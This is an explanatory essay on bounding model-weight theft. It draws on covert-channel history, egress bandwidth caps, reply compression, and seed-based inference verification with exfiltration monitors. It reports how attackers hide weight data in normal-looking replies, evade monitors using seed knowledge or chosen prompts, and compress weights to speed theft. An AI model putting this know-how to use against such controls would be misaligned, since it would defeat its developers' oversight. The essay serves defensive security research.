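Some researchers have proposed measuring a leak by how much it helps an attacker guess the secret. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) compares two programs that mutual information ranks in the wrong order. In both, the secret is a uniformly random 64-bit key. Program A publishes the entire key if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise publishes a fixed value. Program B always publishes the last nine bits.

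| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key in one try | At least 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Leakage on Smith's measure | About 61 bits | 9 bits |

Measured by mutual information, program B leaks slightly more than program A. But if a thousand users each had their own key, program A would reveal about 125 of the keys in full, while program B would leave 55 bits of every key unknown.

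Smith's measure uses V, the probability that the attacker's best single guess is right, averaged over the program's possible outputs. The remaining uncertainty, called min-entropy, is −log₂ V, and the leakage is the drop in min-entropy when the program runs. Before either program runs, V is 1 in 2⁶⁴ and the min-entropy is 64 bits. Program A raises V to about 1 in 8, which leaves about 3 bits, so it leaks about 61 bits.

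This is less damaging to the evaluators' method than it looks, because they calculated capacity, which is defined for a sender who can choose what to send. A Trojan horse using program A as a channel would submit only values that end in three 0s, all of which would get through. The capacity is therefore about 61 bits per use. Smith proved that the new measure equals capacity when the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, but suspected that this might be a coincidence, since the equality does not hold for programs that make random choices.

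A noisy channel can be more dangerous than a noiseless one with a higher capacity. For example, suppose High sends 64 bits at once, and Low receives all of them one time in eight and an error message the other seven. This channel's capacity is 8 bits per use, less than that of a noiseless channel that carries 9. But if High can use each channel only once, the noisy one is far more dangerous for a 64-bit key. If High can use them repeatedly, the difference mostly disappears, because each needs about eight uses to deliver the key.

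Smith also warned against relying on any single number, including min-entropy. A third program, C, always publishes everything except the last three bits of the key. It leaks 61 bits by Smith's measure, almost exactly as much as program A. An attacker with eight guesses will succeed against C, so C is worse if wrong guesses have no consequences. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because the attacker knows whether the key has leaked and can wait until it has.

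The leakage from a single test does not determine how much an attacker learns from many tests. Testing whether a key equals a particular guess leaks 1 bit on Smith's min-entropy measure, and so does testing whether the key is larger than the guess. With a 64-bit key, 64 well-chosen comparisons reveal the whole key, but 64 equality tests reveal almost nothing. Researchers in quantitative information flow have not agreed on a replacement for Shannon's measures, and *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the choice between Shannon entropy and min-entropy as a long-standing debate.

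### What the thresholds achieved

The thresholds were easier to apply than these alternatives. An evaluator needed only the channel's rate, which a developer could estimate by timing a few system calls. The small message criterion requires someone to decide which short secrets matter and for how long, and Smith's measure requires a probability for every possible secret. An evaluator in the 1980s had the information for neither, because the same product might hold satellite images at one site and keys at another.

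Bandwidth thresholds also gave repeatable results. Two evaluators with the same timings and formula should get the same rate and put it on the same side of a threshold. They could easily disagree about how much harm a leak would do, which ITSEC sometimes left them to judge.

The Orange Book required developers to measure their covert channels, and its thresholds gave them a reason to act on the measurements. Honeywell, for example, closed or slowed all ten Multics storage channels that exceeded 100 bits per second. Without a threshold, it might have only documented them.

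A documented rate was useful even to a site that rejected the thresholds. If a vendor reported a channel of 0.5 bits per second, an accreditor whose system held 256-bit keys could calculate that a key might leak in eight and a half minutes. The accreditor could then lengthen the system's delays or keep the keys on another machine.

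## Applying bit-rate limits to AI model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's safeguards. According to a paper on confidential computing from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A bit-rate limit that barely protects a cryptographic key can therefore protect weights for centuries.

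### The argument from size

A thief who needs the whole file has to wait for

time = bits needed / total rate.

The total rate is the sum of the rates of every path the thief can use. For 1 terabyte of weights and a 256-bit key, the times are:

| Total rate (bits per second) | 1 terabyte of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 million years | 43 minutes |
| 1 | About 250,000 years | 4 minutes |
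| 100 | 2,500 years | 3 seconds |
| 10,000 | 25 years | 0.03 seconds |
| 254,000 | 1 year | 0.001 seconds |

Even a covert channel running at 100 bits per second, which the Orange Book calls "high", doesn't threaten a model's weights, because they are so large. Size also protected Gligor's archive of satellite images, but a single image was worth something to a thief, whereas a small fraction of a model's weights is probably worth very little.

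Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed that developers use this advantage deliberately by capping the total data that leaves the servers running a model. With this cap, called an egress limit, an attacker who has taken complete control of the servers still cannot get the weights out quickly.

The cap can't be lower than the amount of data customers need to receive, so the scheme works only if a model's total output is not much larger than its weights. Greenblatt thought this likely for a developer's best model. A developer that spent far more on running a model than on training it would probably do better to train a stronger one. Output should therefore stay within a factor of 10 or 100 of the training text, and might be much smaller. Models also read far more text than they write, and the text they read does not have to leave the data centre.

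Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. If each token could be compressed to 0.1 bits, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would be as large as the weights. In experiments that Fabien Roger ran for Greenblatt's proposal, compression got below 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures.

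Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that a developer could cheaply use an upload limit to force anyone stealing the weights to break into the building. He estimated a chance of about 60% that compression and upload limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had added "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" to the computing environments that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 security controls it introduced with Claude Opus 4. The bandwidth controls limit the rate of outbound traffic, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

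Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full account of these measures, calls the egress controls experimental. Setting a limit had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also saw the controls as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

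Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists egress bandwidth controls first among ten notable protections for its weights. It claims only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The entry gives no rate, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take. The protections as a whole are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack.

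Anthropic still listed the egress controls in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten protections without identifying which six, so the egress controls may have exceptions missing from the public version.

### Hardware caps in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to resist attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft adapts NIST's catalogue of controls and puts its bandwidth cap under the control for preventing exfiltration (the removal of data) rather than SC-31, the control for covert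 channel analysis.

In the draft, every system that needs direct access to the weights sits inside a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single building. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave, so the cap holds even if attackers take over the software or nobody notices the theft. The organisation sets the cap according to the model's size and the threat it faces, so that stealing the weights would take an attacker unacceptably long. Thiergart and colleagues state that this approach assumes the weights are "substantially larger" than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and that an organisation needs other controls if they are not.

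The draft suggests several ways to keep the necessary outputs small. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can go inside the enclave. The enclave can also summarise results before sending them, or remove the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The draft is mainly intended for a company that uses its best model to automate its own research, so the enclave may not need to send replies to millions of customers.

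The cap also has drawbacks. Enclaves in different buildings cannot connect directly over a network, and any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists the specific thresholds among its open questions.

### Compressing text to lower the cap

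A busy commercial service has to output a large amount of data. Rinberg (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A cap just high enough for that traffic would be about 93 million bits per second, and a thief who could use all of it could copy the weights in about a day.

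The traffic estimate is shaky. Rinberg started from about 1 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and assumed 2 bytes per token. That comes to 2 terabytes, but Rinberg wrote 500 gigabytes. Rinberg also assumed that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, so the corrected result is 4 terabytes a day. A commenter on the post thought output was nearer 10% of tokens, which would lower the figure to 0.8 terabytes.

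Building on Greenblatt's proposal, Rinberg proposes compressing replies before they leave the protected servers and restoring them outside, so that the developer can lower the cap without cutting off customers. The method runs a weaker model, whose loss the developer can accept, on both sides of the boundary. This model predicts each next token, and a coder uses few bits for tokens the model predicts with high probability and more for unlikely ones.

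Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far chatbot output can be compressed. A general-purpose model compressed conversations to 18% of their original size. Adding small sets of weights trained on particular topics, and choosing among them based on the user's prompt, reduced this to 10%. For competition maths problems, they asked the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible and kept the most compressible of ten attempts. This reduced the answers to 3.4% of their original size, but the customer no longer received the original wording.

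In the most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model can run its own copy of the small one to work out what the questions will be, so only the ten answers have to leave. If the same ratios held for all of Rinberg's estimated traffic, the cap could fall as follows:

| Treatment of replies | Size after compression | Cap needed (bits per second) | Time to leak 1 terabyte |
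|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93 million | 1 day |
| Exact compression, with topic weights | 10% | 9.3 million | 10 days |
| Brief rewriting, then compression | 3.4% | 3.1 million | 29 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06 to 0.37% | 56,000 to 340,000 | 9 months to 4.6 years |

Only the last row gets near a year, and that method is not ready for use. The researchers tested the small model on problems that it had failed and the large model could solve. After asking ten questions, the small model solved between 7% and 72% of these problems, depending on the test. But much of this improvement came from asking the questions. On a set of school maths problems, the small model solved 19% of those it had previously failed when it answered its own questions and 23% when the large model answered them. The large model could also see the correct answer, which it would not have with a real customer.

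Exact compression is closer to practical use, but the weaker model must make identical predictions during compression and decompression, so small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a reply unreadable. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that an attacker can use the same methods to send more information in each permitted bit.

### What transfers from covert channel analysis

An Orange Book evaluator had to find the covert channels inside a system one by one. An egress limit makes much of this search unnecessary, because everything sent over a capped cable counts towards the cap, including replies to customers, ordinary file transfers and unidentified covert signals. The fast channels between GPUs also matter less if both GPUs are inside the enclave, since the receiver still has to get the data out of the enclave.

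The search moves to the physical boundary, where someone has to find every path that bypasses the cap, including maintenance networks, radio emissions, power lines and people carrying drives. The SL5 draft therefore calls for shielded racks, power conditioning and a ban on wireless devices. Greenblatt accepted that physical theft would remain possible. A cap of any size would not stop a thief from carrying out a 1-terabyte drive.

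A hardware cap makes the worst case easier to estimate, because the designer chooses the maximum rate instead of working it out from timings. The worst case is equally clear for an uncapped connection of 1 billion bits per second, which could transfer 1 terabyte in about two and a quarter hours.

However, the cap has to count everything that can carry information. Greenblatt pointed out that an attacker might use the addressing and formatting data attached to each message. The timing of messages can also carry information that a byte counter misses. If a link sends 1,000 messages a second and the attacker can delay each by one of 16 distinguishable amounts, the delays carry up to 4,000 extra bits per second. That would hardly speed up the theft of 1 terabyte through a cap of 254,000 bits per second, but it could leak a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second. Sending messages on a fixed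 schedule would close this channel.

Per-channel thresholds do not transfer. A single channel of 10,000 bits per second needs 25 years to leak 1 terabyte, which sounds safe. But if 1,000 machines hold the weights and each has such a channel, every machine can send a different thousandth of the file, and the theft takes nine days. The limit therefore has to apply to all the channels together, for as long as the weights are worth stealing:

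r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ < S / L.

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rates of the channels, S is the size in bits of the smallest copy that would satisfy the thief, and L is the useful life of the weights in seconds. For a 1-terabyte model that stays valuable for two years, the rates must add up to less than about 127,000 bits per second. If ten data centres each hold a copy, each one's share of that limit is only about 12,700 bits per second. Rinberg's estimate of OpenAI's traffic is more than 700 times the total limit, so a company with that much traffic could not rely on the cap alone.

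The sum also has to include copies that other companies host. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. In 2025 Anthropic required such partners to have equivalent security controls and named nine kinds, from access approval to penetration testing. Egress limits were not among them, though the list may not have been complete.

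The Orange Book's practice of auditing covert channels carries over well to model weights, because a thief who wants to copy them quickly has to move a conspicuous amount of data. Orange Book auditing left a channel's capacity unchanged, but an egress limit also caps how much data can escape before anyone responds. If an alarm leads to a block within an hour, a thief sending 93 million bits per second gets at most about 42 gigabytes, or 4% of the file. One commenter objected to Rinberg's one-day estimate, arguing that OpenAI would notice if every customer request failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, and presents the cap as a way to allow more time for monitoring and response.

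An attacker who used only 1% of the available capacity would need 100 days to extract the weights, but the extra traffic might look like ordinary variation. An alarm for sudden peaks would miss it, so the audit has to track cumulative totals and compare them with what customers received. That comparison would still miss data hidden in the wording of genuine replies.

### Smaller files and growing traffic

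The size argument depends on the smallest copy a thief would accept, which may be much smaller than the file on the server. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that attackers could compress weights up to 16-fold with little loss, reducing the time needed to steal them from months to days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues extend this work in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Even a thief who wants an exact copy can save some time, since *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports substantial redundancy in current weights.

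If the weights are compressed 16-fold, a cap of 254,000 bits per second protects a 1-terabyte model for 23 days instead of a year. To get back to a year, the developer has to lower the cap to about 16,000 bits per second. Compressing the outgoing text by a factor of 10 is not enough to offset that 16-fold reduction. The hour's delay before a block also becomes much more serious, because the 42 gigabytes that can leave in that time are two-thirds of the compressed file.

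An attacker could also use the developer's own machines to train a smaller imitation of the model and steal that. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many GPUs for a long time. Part of a model might have some value, perhaps as a starting point for further training, so a safer cap would limit a thief to a small fraction of the weights during the model's useful life.

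Legitimate traffic may also grow faster than model size. If customers need twice as much output from a model of the same size, the cap has to double and the protected time halves. Greenblatt later added that the proposal looked somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models that do more computation per answer. The effect is limited because most of that computation produces reasoning text that customers do not need to receive. The largest models have also kept growing. The commenter who estimated output tokens cites Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 and 6 trillion for Grok 5.

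### Small secrets stored beside the weights

A cap designed for weights does almost nothing to protect smaller secrets on the same servers. Keeping a 256-bit key from leaking within a year would require a total rate below 0.000008 bits per second, or about one bit every day and a half, which is too slow for any useful connection.

Some of these keys protect the weights themselves. Under the SL5 draft, large files move between enclaves on encrypted drives. A thief who has copied such a drive needs only the key from the enclave, not 8 trillion bits. The draft therefore protects keys separately, by requiring each AI chip in an enclave to have a dedicated secure component that stores the keys for its encrypted data paths. The host computer must be unable to read these keys. This resembles the accreditor's option of moving keys to another machine.

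Small add-on weights are harder to isolate because the model uses them to answer requests. A company can adapt a public model to private data by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights. The public model's size gives no protection, since an attacker can download it and needs to steal only the adapter. Rinberg puts a typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes and estimates, from the habits of about 20 colleagues, that a team sends out around 0.7 gigabytes a day. An attacker who used all of that capacity could take the adapter in about 20 minutes to 7 hours.

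Training methods may be smaller still. A report by RAND, a research institute, ranks new techniques and design know-how among the most strategically valuable assets in AI. A 20-page description of one technique contains about 320,000 bits, which would take just over a second to leak at 254,000 bits per second and less than four days at 1 bit per second. The description cannot be locked inside a chip, as a key can, because researchers have to read it. Much of the research in the SL5 design also takes place outside the weight enclaves and their bandwidth caps. Protecting that research depends on having no outside network connection and on vetting and monitoring the people who work with it.

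## Bounding data hidden in a language model's permitted outputs

An egress limit has to leave room for replies to customers, which *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates at about 1 terabyte a day for OpenAI. An attacker who controls the server running a model could hide pieces of the weights in replies that still read normally. This is a covert channel inside a legitimate one, as with the bill in Lampson's example.

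Lampson's remedy of fixing the bill in advance would not work here, because nobody can decide beforehand what a language model will write. In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed having a second computer work out afterwards what the first should have sent, which is possible because a reply is almost completely determined by the prompt and one random number.

### Recomputing the reply

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a program called a sampler uses random numbers to choose among the more likely ones. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed, and always produces the same sequence from the same seed.

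The check works like this:

1. A gateway logs each prompt and reply, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged replies at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the logged reply through a trusted copy of the model, which produces the scores for every position in one pass.
4. It applies the same random numbers to those scores, finds the token the sampler should have chosen at each position, and compares it with the token that customers received.

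The third step uses the logged reply because a newly generated one could differ harmlessly near the beginning, which would change everything after it. Checking is also faster than writing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same technique, reports that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text.

### Why honest replies do not match exactly

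Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they add very long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in those scores can change which token the model outputs.

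Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens match when the seed is the same, and that where they differ there are usually only two or three candidates. Much of the variation seems to come from running a busy service. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times to OpenAI's 4o-mini with a fixed seed and mapped where the replies diverged. The model continued in more than one way at about 5% of points. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, this happened at 0.2% of points.

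A verifier that required an exact match would often flag honest replies, so it has to allow some differences. An attacker can hide data in those differences.

### The bound on hidden data

For each token in the reply, the verifier estimates how likely it is that honest operation would have produced it, given the seed and ordinary numerical noise. The most common kind of sampler adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier can measure how far the total for the token in the reply falls below the highest total. Noise could easily explain a gap of 0.01 but is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.

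Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position t, and |Aₜ| the number of tokens in it. A reply made only of acceptable tokens can carry at most

log₂ |A₁| + log₂ |A₂| + log₂ |A₃| + …

bits of hidden data, whatever code the attacker uses. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries at most one bit. If a 500-token reply has two acceptable tokens at ten positions and one everywhere else, the limit is 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per token.

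Rinberg and colleagues call an unacceptable token "suspicious" if it is among the model's few highest-scoring tokens before random values are added to the scores, and "dangerous" otherwise. They assume the attacker hides as much data in each token as it can carry, which is 3 bits for a suspicious token if the cutoff is the top eight and about 17 bits for a dangerous one.

One study tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data, with about 0.01% of honest tokens wrongly flagged as dangerous. At 1 terabyte of replies a day, less than 5 gigabytes could be hidden data, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*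 (2026) puts the remaining capacity for hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token.

The factor of 200 somewhat overstates the method's benefit. It compares a verified service with one where the attacker may send any token, and such replies would be gibberish that a simple filter for improbable text could catch. Text that reads normally can hide no more than its own entropy, which Roger's compression experiments suggest is below 1 bit per token. At 1 bit per token and 2 bytes of traffic per token, stealing 1 terabyte takes about 16 days. Verification therefore improves on a good filter by a factor of about 12.

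Rinberg and colleagues assumed that an outside accomplice could send any prompt, but they measured the leak on ordinary prompts and left the worst case open. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the slowdown drops to between 60 and 118 times when the attacker controls the prompts. That shortens the theft from 200 days to two to four months, or to about four to seven days if the attacker also compresses the weights 16-fold.

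The gain from verification does not multiply with the gain from compressing replies. Compression lowers the cap on the cable but leaves the number of tokens the same, and verification limits the hidden bits in each token. If compression lowers the cap to 100 gigabytes a day and verification limits hidden data to 5, the attacker can still get up to 5 gigabytes a day.

Developers could reduce the remaining capacity for hidden data by making the arithmetic repeatable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that many fast systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests are the same. It also suggests adding just enough noise to the scores to mask the hardware's variations. Perfect repeatability would allow only one reply to each request, which is close to noninterference, at least for the text. Rinberg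 and colleagues put the current overhead at about 60% more computing for each reply. A developer would still need the logs and the verification server to check that the reply sent was the repeatable one.

### Checking evidence continuously

A service that checked all 500 billion tokens it sent each day would produce 50 million false flags a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, more than any security team could investigate individually. Rinberg and colleagues left the developer to decide how to combine the flags into an alarm.

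*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a monitor that checks each reply as a whole for a mismatch too wide for noise to explain easily. It uses seven thresholds for "too wide". Counting mismatches of any width would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one.

For each threshold the monitor keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After every reply it multiplies the score by

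1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ sets the size of the step. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A reply with a wide mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If hidden data raises the frequency of wide mismatches to 40%, the score climbs quickly.

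The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. That average behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the game lasts. Adding another 0.5% for the risk that q is too low brings the maximum chance of ever getting a false alarm to 1%. By contrast, an ordinary statistical test repeated after every reply will eventually give a false alarm. The 1% limit applies to each monitor separately, so a company running 1,000 of them could expect up to ten false alarms.

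Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. The first does not know the seed, so it cannot tell which token the verifier expects. The second knows the seed, so it can deviate where deviations look most like noise. For the first attacker, the table gives the median number of replies before the alarm. For the second, it gives the share of 1,000 simulated streams that set off the alarm within 250 replies, at three rates of leakage.

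| Model | No seed: replies before alarm | With seed, 0.007–0.010 bits per token | With seed, 0.017–0.026 bits per token | With seed, 0.030–0.047 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor detected the first attacker in every stream and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. The team compared it with an alarm triggered by the first token labeled "dangerous", which went off on nearly every honest stream and never detected the first attacker. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their labels this way, so the comparison mostly shows that token-level flags need to be pooled somehow.

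The results against the second attacker depend heavily on the model. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both had three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models, including more wide ones, which made the attacker harder to detect. The team warned that four models are too few to attribute this to the mixture-of-experts design. The simulated streams for each model all came from the same 250 replies, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be.

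### Comparison with the 1980s

The bound on hidden data is a capacity estimate of the kind the Orange Book required. Millen counted the messages High could send in a given time, and Rinberg and colleagues count the tokens the server could send without detection. Their figure is an upper bound for the replies they tested. That is more useful to a defender than Hu's figure of 10 bits per second for the VAX bus, which is a lower bound because it comes from one working attack.

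On a busy Multics machine, though, noise from other users' work garbled the signal and slowed the leak. With a language model, the receiver gets every token exactly as the server sent it, and noise only makes it harder for the verifier to determine what the server should have sent.

The sampling seed serves the same purpose as the extra fields that Shieh and Gligor added to audit records. It usually lets a verifier determine which token the model should have produced, rather than only whether the token was plausible. A plausibility check alone would miss a careful attacker, who sends only plausible tokens.

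Random checks also take far less work than reading a whole audit log. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that one GPU could run the checks for about 200,000 GPUs that serve customers.

### What the defender has to trust

The analysis by Rinberg and colleagues holds only under these conditions:

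- The verification server runs its code correctly, and the attacker cannot use it to leak the weights.
- The log contains every message that leaves, exactly as it left, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which replies the server will check.
- The seeds come from a trusted source. An attacker who could pick them, or retry until a convenient one came up, could send information through the choice of seed.
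- The attacker has no other way out, such as the timing of replies, a developer's laptop or a stolen drive.
- The model's intended behaviour does not itself reveal the weights. Rinberg and colleagues exclude such models, and a trusted copy would reproduce the leak and pass it as honest.

The condition on the log may be the hardest to meet. The attacker controls the model server, so the logging has to happen on a machine the attacker does not control.

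Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also require that the honest replies used to set q come from a period when the server was clean, and that later traffic resemble them. New hardware, a change in what customers ask, or an attacker who chooses the prompts can break the 1% guarantee.

### Short secrets

Neither method does much to protect a cryptographic key. The bound for Qwen3-30B-A3B allows 5 gigabytes a day across the whole service, or about 460,000 bits per second, which is enough to leak a 256-bit key in less than a millisecond. A single server could leak the key in six or seven replies of 500 tokens.

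Random checks make this worse. Stealing a key may require tampering with only one reply, whereas stealing the weights requires tampering with so many that the sample is bound to include some. If the verifier checks one reply in 10,000, a thief who needs only one has a 99.99% chance of escaping notice. Checking every reply before it is sent would remove this weakness, but at the speeds Karvonen and colleagues report, it would add a fifth to a third to the computing needed to write the replies, and customers would have to wait.

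Continuous monitoring is usually too slow as well. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker without the seed could have sent roughly 470 bits before the median alarm, and the attacker with the seed could have sent about 2,100 bits in 250 replies without triggering any alarm. Llama-3.2-3B was the only one of the four models on which the median alarm came before the attacker could have sent a whole key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that limiting leakage to a few hundredths of a bit per token may slow the theft of weights enough but does not protect small secrets.

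Unlike keys, customers' private prompts cannot be moved to another machine, because the model has to read them. At the highest leak rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaking a 2,000-character page would take about 1,900 replies. A service that sends 500 million replies a day sends that many in a third of a second.
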